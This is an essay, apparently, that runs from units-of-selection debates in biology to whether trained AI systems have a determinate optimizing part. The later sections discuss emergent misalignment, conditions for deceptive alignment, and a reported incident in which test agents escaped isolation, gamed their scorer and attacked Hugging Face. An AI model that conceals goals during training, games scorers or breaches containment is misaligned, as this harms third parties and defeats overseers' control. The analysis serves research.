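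His example comes from a 1999 textbook by Sterelny and Paul Griffiths. Some beavers help build dams and others don't. From fittest to least fit, they are idlers among builders, builders among builders, idlers among idlers, and builders among idlers, which is the same order as in the first table of altruists. Builders can still do better on average than idlers, because most builders live with other builders. Sterelny and Griffiths think that this individualist account is as good as one that gives fitness to groups, since both include how the beavers are grouped.

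In *Unto Others*, Sober and Wilson accepted individualist models as ways of representing the results of group selection, but not as a rival account of its causes. Boucher calls this "pluralism in name only". An opponent could just as easily call group selection a legitimate way of describing what is really selection among genes, and each side would then accept the other's theory only as a version of its own.

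Behind this criticism is a general argument:

1. The group-level account implies that groups are interactors, that they bear fitness and that some adaptations may belong to them. The individualist account implies that only individuals play these roles.
2. If the two accounts are equally correct, there can be no fact about which entities play these roles.
3. Realism requires such a fact.
4. So nobody can be a realist and a model pluralist about the same case.

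The argument is valid, but the first premise is doubtful. The statement that a builder among builders leaves three young does not imply that groups are not interactors, just as a road map without contour lines does not imply that the country is flat. If the individualist account consists of such statements and facts about which beavers live where, it can be true while groups are also interactors. It conflicts with the group-level account only if we add that individuals are the *only* interactors.

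Robert Wilson had posed a related dilemma for pluralists. On the group-level view, groups are agents in the process of selection, but Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's equations don't include such roles. If the models consist only of the equations, translating them does not show that the two views agree. If the models also include claims about the roles of groups, pluralists have to show that these claims can be translated too, and Robert Wilson doubts that they can be.

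A pluralist can accept the first half of the dilemma by saying that the equations are equally correct and treating the question about interactors as a further question of fact. Boucher would call this pluralism in name only too, but it has some content. It denies both that the individual-level model is false and that it has to leave out something that made a difference, and monists often claim one or the other. It also avoids the dispute over which theory is a version of the other, because both accounts include all four figures for the beavers.

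Boucher defines genuine pluralism as requiring accounts that contradict each other and are still equally correct, so it is incompatible with realism by definition. His criticism of *Unto Others* is fair, because Sober and Wilson called themselves pluralists there but treated the individualist model as second best. In their 2002 reply, they denied that individual-level statements always miss the causes, which comes closer to being both pluralist and realist.

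Antirealist pluralists also have to say what is wrong with a sentence like "selection acted on the groups". Boucher distinguishes two answers in a footnote. An instrumentalist would say all such sentences are false but useful. A non-factualist would say they are neither true nor false, because "unit of selection" does not name a property. The instrumentalist answer is hard to reconcile with calling two accounts equally *correct*, unless "correct" means only that they give the right predictions.

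In *Pluralism, Antirealism, and the Units of Selection* (1997), Timothy Shanahan rejected Sterelny and Kitcher's antirealism but tried to keep the virtues of their approach in a position he called Inclusive Hierarchical Monism. As the name suggests, a monist need not insist on a narrow account. If two descriptions are both true, a monist can join them into a longer true description and call this the correct one. But such a monist differs little from a realist who accepts many partial descriptions.

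### Facts in some cases and conventions in others

Sterelny and Griffiths combine the two positions differently, as realists about some cases and pluralists about others, a view Okasha calls local pluralism. In their view, an ant colony is an interactor as a matter of fact, because it is so cohesive and its members depend on one another so much. For looser groups, such as baboon troops and beaver families, they think we may choose whether to take the "interactor stance". They borrow the idea from Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict what it will do.

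Boucher finds this mixture hard to understand. He argues that either there is an objective count of interactors or there isn't, and that it would be odd to say that electrons really exist but that there is no fact about whether protons do. If baboon troops are interactors only in the sense that we can treat them as such, they are not really interactors, and the individualists are right about them.

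The comparison with particles seems unfair, because plenty of questions have an answer in some cases and not in others. A flowing river has an upstream direction, but on a still pond we can call either end upstream. This is coherent because the flow of the water explains the difference. A local pluralist needs a similar explanation, and one candidate is that ant colonies found new colonies, while most trait groups just break up. So local pluralism is coherent, although its defenders still have to argue that the question about loose groups has no answer.

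Boucher is more persuasive when he distinguishes convention from vagueness. A man with very little hair may be a borderline case of baldness. This is a fact about his head, and it doesn't make "he is bald" and "he is not bald" equally correct. Similarly, a clump of cells on its way to becoming a body may be a borderline case of a unit of selection. Godfrey-Smith's graded criteria imply many such cases, but they don't support conventionalism, since a borderline case is borderline whichever model we use.

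By 2023 Boucher had decided in favour of realism. He argues in *An argument for global realism about the units of selection* (2023) that there is always, or nearly always, a fact about the level at which selection acts. He first proposes that selection is guaranteed to act at a level if the entities there differ in how many new entities of the same kind they produce, these differences are heritable, and a trait at that level causes them. He thinks that organisms and ant colonies meet these conditions, so there is at least sometimes a fact about levels.

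The trait can be just an average. Suppose large horses do better than small ones within each of two species, but the species of small horses splits into new species more often because its members are small. Selection among horses then favours large bodies, and selection among species favours small ones.

This is a good argument against conventionalism about every case, but it does not rule out local pluralism. Boucher rejects local pluralism mainly because a world with facts about the level of selection in every case would be simpler and more unified. Simplicity is a weak reason here, because the existence of such facts in some cases does not show that they exist in all.

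Boucher also argues that selection in temporary groups (MLS1) is always selection among particles. He reasons that the groups leave no daughter groups, that their fitness is just the sum or average of their members' fitness, and that altruism can evolve on a grid without any groups. But groups could still make a difference where they exist, even if altruism can evolve without them. His main reason is that selection at a level requires reproduction at that level, and he admits that he might seem to be begging the question. Sober and David Sloan Wilson claimed in *Unto Others* that such groups do reproduce, but Boucher thinks this stretches the notion of reproduction too far. In the standard models the groups break up and new ones form later from the whole population, so this disagreement is largely about what should count as reproduction.

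### Which combinations are consistent

Whether a pluralist can be a realist depends on what she is a pluralist and a realist about:

| Pluralism about | Realism about | Consistent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of two equivalent sets of equations to use | Whether selection acts at a level | Yes |
| Which of several true explanations to give | Whether selection acts at a level, and where it is stronger | Yes |
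| How much of the change to credit to each level | Whether selection acts at a level | Yes |
| How much of the change to credit to each level | The exact strength of selection at each level | No |
| Where to draw the line between an entity and its environment | The causes of the change | Yes |
| Whether loose groups are interactors | Whether ant colonies are interactors | Yes, if some factual difference explains it |
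| Whether a particular group is an interactor | Whether that same group is an interactor | No |

The row about entities and their environments describes Waters's position. Boucher lists him among the antirealists, which seems wrong because Waters is a realist about causes, though not about levels in the usual sense.

Sterelny and Kitcher originally held that the same selection process can have equally adequate accounts and that there are no targets of selection. These two claims are also consistent, but the first gives little support to the second. Two accounts of the beavers can be equally adequate even if there is a fact about whether a colony shares the benefits of its dam as a whole. A biologist could look for that fact by breaking the dam and seeing which beavers suffer.

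## Whether a trained AI system has a determinate optimizing part

Some arguments about AI alignment assume that a trained system has an optimizing part, meaning a part that we can correctly describe as selecting outputs by how well they serve an objective. Researchers might hope to identify such a part by interfering with one part of the system and seeing what changes, just as a biologist can break a dam to see which beavers suffer.

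Most current AI systems contain a neural network, which is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program gives the network examples, scores its outputs and changes the weights slightly to improve the score. A language model is a network trained to continue text. A circuit is a group of connected units in a network that do one job together, such as recognizing a question. A persona is a character that a language model can keep speaking as, such as a helpful assistant or the villain of a story.

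### Six candidates

Suppose a system built on a language model books flights for people and reliably finds cheap ones. At least six things might be what optimizes:

| Candidate | How it might select for cheap flights |
| --- | --- |
| The training process | It changed the weights in whatever direction made cheap bookings more likely |
| The whole network | It compares the available flights and picks the cheapest |
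| A component | One circuit ranks the flights, while the rest of the network reads the request and writes the reply |
| A simulated character | The network predicts what a thrifty travel agent would write, and only the character is thrifty |
| The model with its tools | The model calls a search program, which sorts the flights by price |
| A group of copies | Several copies of the model propose flights and criticize one another's proposals until one is left |

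Some of these are compatible. The training process and the network can both optimize, at different times, since training usually ends before the system is deployed. It is harder to choose between the network and the character, or between the model and the model with its tools. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) favours a wide boundary, describing an agentic system in terms of the interaction between humans, agents and their environment. But if the search program does all the sorting, the sorting still happens in one place, even if we draw the boundary around the whole system.

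### Where the comparison with biology fails

These candidates are not levels of selection. Ordinary training uses one set of weights. The program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the score, then adjusts all the weights together. No weight leaves more copies than another, so the weights do not meet Lewontin's conditions. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's translation does not apply either, because it needs particles that reproduce and collectives whose output they share.

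Some training methods keep many versions of a network, copy the ones that score best and discard the rest. Those versions can form a Darwinian population, but the selection is among whole networks, not among their parts.

The candidates also don't nest the way genes, organisms and groups do. A circuit is part of a network, but a simulated character is not part of the network in the same sense, and the training process is not made of networks.

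The way of arguing carries over from biology to trained AI systems. Waters showed that a biologist can count the same factor as part of an entity or as part of its environment, and an engineer can do the same with a circuit or a search program. We can then ask, as in biology, whether the two descriptions disagree about anything that happens.

### Two modules and three actions

"There is no fact about which part optimizes" could mean three things. We might not know the answer. The word "optimizes" might be vague, so that the system is a borderline case. Or two descriptions might fit all the facts equally well. Only the last resembles conventionalism about levels of selection. A small invented system makes it easier to tell the three apart.

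The system has two modules, each of which scores the actions a, b and c. It adds the scores and takes the action with the highest sum:

| | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Module 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Module 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The system takes b. We can describe it as one maximizer whose objective is the bottom row. We can also describe it as two parties who compromise, since module 1 ranks a highest, module 2 ranks c highest, and both rank b second.

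An engineer who knows only the bottom row can't tell whether the modules disagreed, because two modules that each scored the actions 2, 3 and 2 would produce the same sums. The engineer is only missing information, and could get it by removing a module. Without module 2 the system takes a, and without module 1 it takes c. If the modules had agreed, the system would still take b after losing either one.

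Removing a module therefore shows that the modules conflict, but not that they have objectives of their own. We would predict the same action whether we described the system as one maximizer whose objective has lost a term or as a compromise in which one party has lost its opponent.

The word "compromise" can also imply that each party has a veto, which is incompatible with the other description. Suppose there is a fourth action, d, which module 1 scores at 7 and module 2 at 0. The system takes d, because d's total of 7 is more than b's 6. Two parties who could each veto an action that gave them nothing would have stayed with b. So if "compromise" implies a veto, the compromise description is false of this system.

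Blocking a module's usual means of influence is a more revealing test. If the engineer in the three-action case changes the last step to count only a quarter of module 1's scores, the sums become 1, 3.75 and 4, and the system takes c, which module 1 scores at 0. If module 1 goes on producing 4, 3 and 0, it is behaving like a fixed formula. But if it begins to produce 16, 12 and 0, the system takes b again. This would be some evidence that the module works towards an outcome, although the engineer would first have to rule out simpler explanations, such as a mechanism that automatically rescales the scores to keep the module's influence constant.

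If the modules turn out to be fixed formulas, the two descriptions agree about every removal and every change to the last step, provided that both keep all six scores and that "compromise" means only adding them up. There is then nothing left to discover, and the choice between the descriptions is a convention. Whether such a simple sum counts as optimizing is a separate question, and it is hard to answer because "optimizes" is vague. The word clearly applies to a chess program that examines millions of positions and clearly doesn't apply to a system that always outputs b without comparing anything. On either description, adding up three pairs of numbers is somewhere in between.

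### Searching for a high score

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed an influential definition of an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. They called a trained network that meets this definition a mesa-optimizer.

The two-module system seems to pass, since it compares three sums and takes the highest, though neither module searches for anything. Which part counts as the optimizer depends on where we draw the boundary. If we draw it around everything, the whole system is the optimizer. If we treat the last step as a separate component, that component does the searching and the modules only supply its input.

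It can also be unclear whether a network represents an objective explicitly. One network might calculate the sums 4, 6 and 4 for actions a, b and c, while another might calculate only that b is better than each of the others by 2. The two networks always take the same action, but the second never calculates how good any action is.

### Behaviour that a goal would predict

Dennett's intentional stance avoids these questions about the inside of a system, because all that matters is how well attributing a goal to the system predicts its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) developed a numerical measure based on this idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*.

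They illustrate it with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a possible goal, such as getting the cheese.
2. Build a model of an imperfect pursuer of that goal, which is otherwise as random as possible, and adjust its competence until it predicts the mouse as well as it can. Here the best model also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.
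3. Compare its predictions with a coin toss. The measure of accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability that each gave to what the mouse actually did.

The model gets −0.50 and the coin toss gets −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

The method appears to favour the single maximizer when applied to the two-module system. A random guess among three actions gets −1.10. A model that maximizes the sum predicts b with certainty, which gives the system the highest possible score, 1.10. With module 1's scores as the goal instead, even the best-fitting model gives b a probability of only 36%, and the system scores 0.09. Module 2's scores give the same result.

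But a goal that assigns 1 to b and 0 to everything else also scores 1.10. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system whose behaviour is not random gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, if we allow a wide enough range of goals. They conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it produces would not be very informative. The measure is more informative about effects further along, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and someone has to decide which effects to include. If a system pursues something nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low.

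In one of their experiments, an agent on a grid of 4 by 10 squares had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. They enlarged the region from one square to four and scored the best policy each time. The score for reaching the region fell, because an easy goal provides less evidence of deliberate pursuit. But the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it still scored highly for the narrower goal of reaching those. One could therefore attribute either goal to the agent.

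MacDermott and colleagues treat a score as evidence provided by a set of variables, and they think a system's behaviour in changed circumstances might distinguish its true goals from spurious ones. They do not conclude that there is no fact about the system's goal.

### Adapting to a changed world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects.

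Their example is also a mouse, but this one stands on ice. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If an experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start choosing left. A stone that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, however well it blocks the water, because it would not change if the pipe got wider.

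A further intervention separates goals from means. If the mouse's final position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to how slippery the ice is. Its position was therefore only a means to getting the cheese.

By this definition an ordinary thermostat is not an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training process of a reinforcement learning system (one that learns from rewards) as an agent, but generally not the finished network, whose weights no longer change.

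The word "generally" is an important qualification for language models. If the flight-booking model reads that an airline now charges extra for luggage, it may choose another flight without any change to its weights. It would then have adapted to a change in the effects of its choices, so the finished network might pass the test after all. We can find out by experiment whether it does.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a real design much like the two modules. In an actor-critic system, the critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor picks the action with the best prediction. If a model of the system includes all the variables, their method finds two agents, an actor that aims for a high prediction and a critic that aims for an accurate one. If the model leaves out the critic and its predictions, the method finds one agent that acts to get rewards. They consider both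 models accurate, though the second is less detailed.

They reject a third model, in which the critic is the only agent, because it wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings. So one system can have two correct descriptions with different numbers of agents, though other descriptions can be wrong. Waters said much the same about the causes of selection.

When a human and a robot share an objective, the method merges them into a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and hope to correct it. The method would presumably also merge a group of copies with a common objective, however many machines they ran on.

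They say explicitly that the results depend on the choice of variables. If a modeller leaves out what an agent ultimately pursues but includes the means to it, the method will label the means as the goal. What counts as a decision or a goal therefore depends on that choice, which they call a frame.

### Authors who claim that the answer is relative

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this to agency as a whole. They start from the view that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that we can't check any of these conditions without first making an arbitrary choice.

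For the boundary, they borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we may count as part of the person or not. For a network that learns from rewards, we could draw the line around all its layers and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. For the goal, they mention a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. We could call this its goal, so we need a further principle to dismiss the goal as meaningless.

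*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, not of the system. The objection is premature, because agency could be relative to a frame of reference, as the speed of someone walking on a moving ship is, and there would still be a fact about it in each frame.

Abel and colleagues go too far when they call the choice of frame arbitrary. Some frames lead to false predictions, as the rejected model of the actor-critic system does. Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, without a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a good frame.

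Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) take the more radical view, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. One of their arguments is that we can always draw finer distinctions between possible goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese, for example, might be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger.

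This argument mostly shows how much we don't know. We could learn more by offering the mouse a different piece of cheese, or by feeding it first. A few very fine distinctions may make no difference to anything the mouse would do, and for those there is plausibly no fact of the matter.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They infer that networks do not directly encode goals, because many different sets of weights can perform the same task. But they admit that the type of program they used might explain the failure. An easier way to find out which task a network has learned is to run it on examples of both. If it does well on only one, there is a fact about which task it learned, even if no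 one can tell from the weights.

Running the system also has limits as a way to identify its goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system may have a goal but fail at the task because it lacks the ability, and that a system with a harmful goal might behave well when doing so is useful to it. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with an analysis of what the network represents internally.

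Of these authors, only Abel and colleagues and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that questions about agency or goals have no observer-independent answer. Neither paper discusses levels of selection, so the parallel with conventionalism in biology is an inference from their arguments.

### Turning a persona up and down

The simulated character is the least familiar candidate, and recent experiments bear on it directly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write insecure code, and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

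In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for what had changed inside the model. They produced the same effect by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects, with 6,000 questions on each. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

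They then used a second network to break down GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, patterns that can be more or less active. They compared the features' activity on 44 test questions before and after the training on bad advice, and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They artificially strengthened each of these and kept the 10 that had the most control over malicious answers. The most effective was a feature for what they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the malicious models behave better. They limited the intervention so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.

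Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same kind of control in four other models. Strengthening a single feature produced malicious answers in up to 62% of cases, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned the rate nearly to normal. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

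*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the persona's pattern of activity before any malicious model exists and compares it with random patterns of matching size. This addresses the possible concern that researchers who start from a malicious model will always find some feature that describes it.

Persona features count as causes of what the model writes by Woodward's test, because changing them changes the output. It doesn't follow that the persona is the optimizing part. Turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature of a room, but the dial doesn't compare temperatures. To show that a villainous persona optimizes, researchers would have to block its usual means and see whether the model finds others. For instance, they could prevent the model from recommending robbery and check whether it steers the user towards some other harm. Wang and colleagues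 measured how often answers were malicious, which doesn't show whether the persona optimizes.

It may also be unclear whether a change has occurred in the character or in the network that simulates it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes a shift of the model's usual assistant towards harmful characters from a breakdown in the model's ability to keep characters apart. It proposes training a model on harmful data while keeping its various characters' answers to questionnaires the same as before. If the assistant still turned harmful, this would show that the shift can happen without the breakdown. So an experiment may be able to distinguish a change in the character from a change in the network, even when the two seem to be descriptions of one thing.

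### A shared workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) reports that language models have a small set of internal representations that many of their circuits can read from and write to. This set might seem a natural place to look for an optimizing part. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these representations to the thoughts that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning, as opposed to the brain activity that controls their posture.

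Researchers found the workspace by measuring how a small change in a model's internal activity affects its chance of producing each word in its vocabulary, now or later, and averaging the effect over 1,000 texts. A representation belongs to the workspace if it makes the model ready to produce a certain word, whether or not the model then produces that word. In one example, the workspace represented the presence of a bug in code that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was processing.

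With the workspace suppressed, the model could still speak fluently and understand its input, but it did worse at more complex reasoning. If choosing a flight takes several steps of reasoning, this suggests that the choice depends on the workspace. But the workspace may only hold intermediate results for circuits elsewhere that do the comparing. Suppressing it would still disrupt the choice, just as taking away the paper someone is using to work out a sum would ruin the calculation.

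The workspace and the simulated character are also hard to separate. After the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the workspace contained the assistant's reactions, such as concern about safety, while the model was still reading the user's message. When the model played some other character, the workspace marked that character's replies as fictional. We could attribute a cautious answer to the assistant character or to a component that represents the assistant's concerns. Unless someone finds an intervention that affects one but not the other, these may be two descriptions of the same process.

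The exact contents of the workspace are partly a matter of choice. There are more word-related patterns than dimensions in the model's activity, so a given state can be broken down into them in more than one way. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a limited number of patterns at a time, a limit they call somewhat arbitrary. Their results still count against calling the workspace itself a convention, and they don't draw that conclusion. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. Removing the newly acquired representations from the workspace largely undid the improvement.

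## What indeterminacy would change in arguments about AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. If some trained systems have no determinate optimizing part, arguments about alignment that rely on one may need revision, and how much depends on why there is none. If two descriptions of a system fit all the facts equally well, an argument can use either, because both predict the same behaviour. If it is vague whether the system optimizes, or if nothing in it selects outputs by an objective, conclusions that depend on the system planning are less secure.

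### The analogy from evolution

*Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a forum post, describes an argument that compares training with natural selection. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Natural selection shaped human beings for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Human beings do not try to maximize their inclusive genetic fitness.
3. So a process that selects for one thing can produce an intelligent being that pursues another.
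4. Developers shape AI systems by selecting for a good score in training.
5. So a trained system may pursue something other than a good score.

The argument doesn't need a determinate optimizing part, because its conclusion requires only that the trained system pursues something. But the first premise depends on a choice of level, because inclusive fitness is a property of organisms. If we say that genes do the maximizing, the first premise becomes "selection favours alleles that leave more copies than their rivals", and the second becomes "the people these alleles help build do not try to multiply them". The maximizer and the thing with desires are then different entities, which makes the mismatch less surprising but also brings the analogy closer to AI, where the training process and the network are different things too.

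Whether human beings fall short depends on what we count. Suppose most couples in a population raise three children, and one couple chooses to stop at two, though they could raise three.

| What we count | This couple | Other couples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of an allele that one parent carries once | 1 on average | 1.5 on average |
| Children | 2 | 3 |
| Growth of the human population in a generation | About 50% | About 50% |

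The couple have chosen to fall behind by a third. Counts of alleles and of children must both show this, because they record the same births. Population growth is a different quantity, and the couple's choice hardly affects it. One commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* uses a similar measure, the success of the whole species, and concludes that humanity is an excellent example of successful alignment.

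*The Evolution Argument Sucks* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It points out that selection doesn't favour numbers of DNA molecules, since animals could easily pack spare copies of their genome into every cell and they don't. Selection spreads heritable traits instead. According to the post, most people want there to be future people who resemble them, so they do want their genes to spread and are "(somewhat) aligned". The point about molecules is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because selection works on differences between alleles, and a wish that humanity should continue doesn't favour any allele over its rivals.

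*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* includes a thought experiment in which you could agree to die and be replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your particular genes as effectively as possible. Most people would refuse, which is evidence for the second premise whichever level of selection we prefer.

The more serious objections have nothing to do with levels of selection. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that what animals learn during their lives is lost when their generation dies, while selection only slightly shifts the balance of traits. AI training, by contrast, changes the network itself. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that a genome would have to specify in advance what an adult brain will want, in any environment. Evolution's failure to do that suggests that developers could not fix a system's goals just by choosing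 its architecture and training settings, but nobody is trying to set goals that way.

The best reply, in a comment below that post, makes the argument without evolution. Training finds a network that scores well, but we don't learn how the network does it, so without further study we can't be confident about what it will do in unfamiliar situations. The post accepts that a selection process can produce something with different goals, and objects only to stronger conclusions. Indeterminacy about levels therefore changes little about the analogy, which still illustrates what can happen but is poor evidence of how likely it is.

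### Deceptive alignment

A system is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training in order to protect a different goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues, who defined the mesa-optimizer in 2019, gave conditions for this in the same paper. In outline:

1. The system has a goal that extends beyond the next change to its weights.
2. It understands that training will change it if it behaves badly.
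3. It expects this threat to end, so that it can pursue its goal later.

All three conditions require something that has the goal, lasts through training and controls what the system does, and it is not obvious what that would be. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), an essay on how people recognize an AI's character, mentions a study that distinguishes six ways to draw the boundary of an AI self: the weights, one running instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, and the model together with the software and setting around it. An instance may end with its conversation, and training keeps changing the weights. A character may survive a change to the weights, but we would still need a reason to think that the character, and not some other part of the network, controls behaviour in training.

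Deception could still occur without a single lasting schemer. A honeybee may die after stinging an intruder, but the tendency to sting survives in the colony. Similarly, one instance of a model could behave well because it recognizes that it is being trained, and then end. There would be no bad behavior to correct, so the tendency to behave well only during training would remain in the weights for later instances.

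The original reason to expect concealment is that almost any goal gives its owner a motive to avoid being changed, so we should take concealment seriously even before we have seen it. If no lasting unit in the system has such a goal, that reason no longer applies, and someone has to show that training actually produces the tendency to conceal. This kind of indeterminacy weakens the argument without defeating it. But if the only open question is whether to attribute the plan to the character or to the network that simulates it, the argument is just as strong, because the plan is there on either description.

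The boundary may also depend on what a model takes itself to be. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* argues that a model's self-identity matters. *This Is So Claude!* mentions the study that tested whether models can adopt each of the six boundaries and whether doing so affects their behaviour. Suppose a model resists changes to its weights when a prompt describes the weights as its self, but accepts those changes when the prompt describes the model as a single conversation. There would then be a fact about what the model protects in each case, but that fact would depend on the prompt.

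### Looking for the objective inside a network

If researchers could read a network's objective from its internal activity, they could catch a deceptive system without waiting for it to misbehave. This plan assumes that the network represents an objective, that there is only one, and that it governs behaviour in new situations as well as familiar ones. Indeterminacy defeats the plan in this form, because there may be no single objective to read.

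The earlier system with two modules shows how the plan could go wrong. It took action b, although one module scored a highest and the other scored c highest. Suppose that b is harmful and the other two actions are safe. A researcher who finds one module and mistakes its scores for the system's objective will expect the system to take a or c, and will wrongly conclude that it is safe. Inspecting the second module in the same way won't help, because neither module scores b highest. The researcher has to know how the system combines the scores.

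The best reply is that safety doesn't require finding the one true objective. It may be enough to find whatever predicts and controls the harmful output, as researchers did when they strengthened and weakened a "toxic persona" feature. *This Is So Claude!* distinguishes finding a way to turn a model's sycophancy (its tendency to flatter users) up and down from finding the boundaries of a single AI mind. Someone who only wants less flattery can accept that researchers have done the first without the second, but she can't infer that the model has no other harmful tendencies, as she could if they had found the whole objective.

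Failing to find an objective in any one circuit would not show that an AI system has no goals. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that describing a system's algorithms correctly does not make it wrong to describe the system as an agent. A deer can be fast even though we can't find its speed in any one of its muscle cells.

### Arguments from behaviour

Some arguments for concern about AI don't depend on any part of the system being an optimizer. AI systems have done harmful things that nobody asked them to do. They are becoming more capable, and good behaviour in tests does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. These premises can all be true whether the network optimizes, a character does, or nothing does. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) identifies an AI agent with the organized loop of behaviour that its components make possible, rather than with any one component,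 such as the language model, the tools or the memory.

Harm doesn't require an agent, even in this broad sense. When a crowd rushes for a narrow exit, people may be crushed even though everyone wants only to get out and the crowd as a whole has no goal. Similarly, AI agents can together use up a shared resource even if each acts reasonably on its own account. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that unsanctioned coordination among AI systems in the near future could help bring about a later takeover, even if the models stay "mostly myopic", which roughly means that they don't plan far ahead. Indeterminacy is therefore no evidence of safety, because it removes only one explanation of how a system might cause harm.

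A critic can fairly reply that behaviour in some situations is a poor guide to behaviour in others. We can predict what a mouse will do in a new maze much better if we know that it wants cheese than if we have only a list of its past turns. People who argue from behaviour alone give up this advantage, but so do people who cite a system's good record as a reason to trust it.

### One aim or twelve hundred

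In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by the research nonprofit METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that the agents with impossible tasks had "a common objective", which was to trick the automated scorer into passing them.

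"Common objective" could mean that each agent wanted to pass its own task, as each person in a queue wants a ticket, or that the agents together wanted as many agents as possible to pass. Many commentators preferred the second reading. Gizmodo wrote that the agents had stopped acting as individuals and formed a "hive mind". Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who was struck by "rational sacrifice" for the greater good.

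The agents' recorded reasoning is more mixed. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have more than one label, and nobody checked the labels in detail. The AI systems labeled 97 agents as seeking information about the scorer, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 as trying to help peers or the collective. The most common motive fits either reading, because information about the scorer would help both the agent that found it and all the others.

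The sacrifices seem to favour the group. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. Many of these agents believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they thought they had little to lose. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," one reasoned before agreeing. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help once that score was lost, so having little to lose does not explain why these agents helped.

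Other agents put themselves first. One planned a risky experiment, estimated that it might have a 20% chance of spoiling its own task, and called it off. In general, agents preferred work that would also help with their own task, though Wijk and colleagues did not notice any that simply used others' work without contributing. The simplest reading is that many agents cared about both their own success and their peers', in different proportions. This explains the sacrifices by the motives of individual agents, without a separate group mind.

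Someone who thinks the group had an aim of its own could point out that its projects outlasted the agents that began them. The agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to a successor, which then directed hundreds of others. If the group had such an aim, we might expect it to replace lost members and carry on. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that an AI analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators, and the attack faded. But so many stopped together that we would expect the attack to fade whether or not the group had its own aim, and Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion either way.

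### What researchers propose to do

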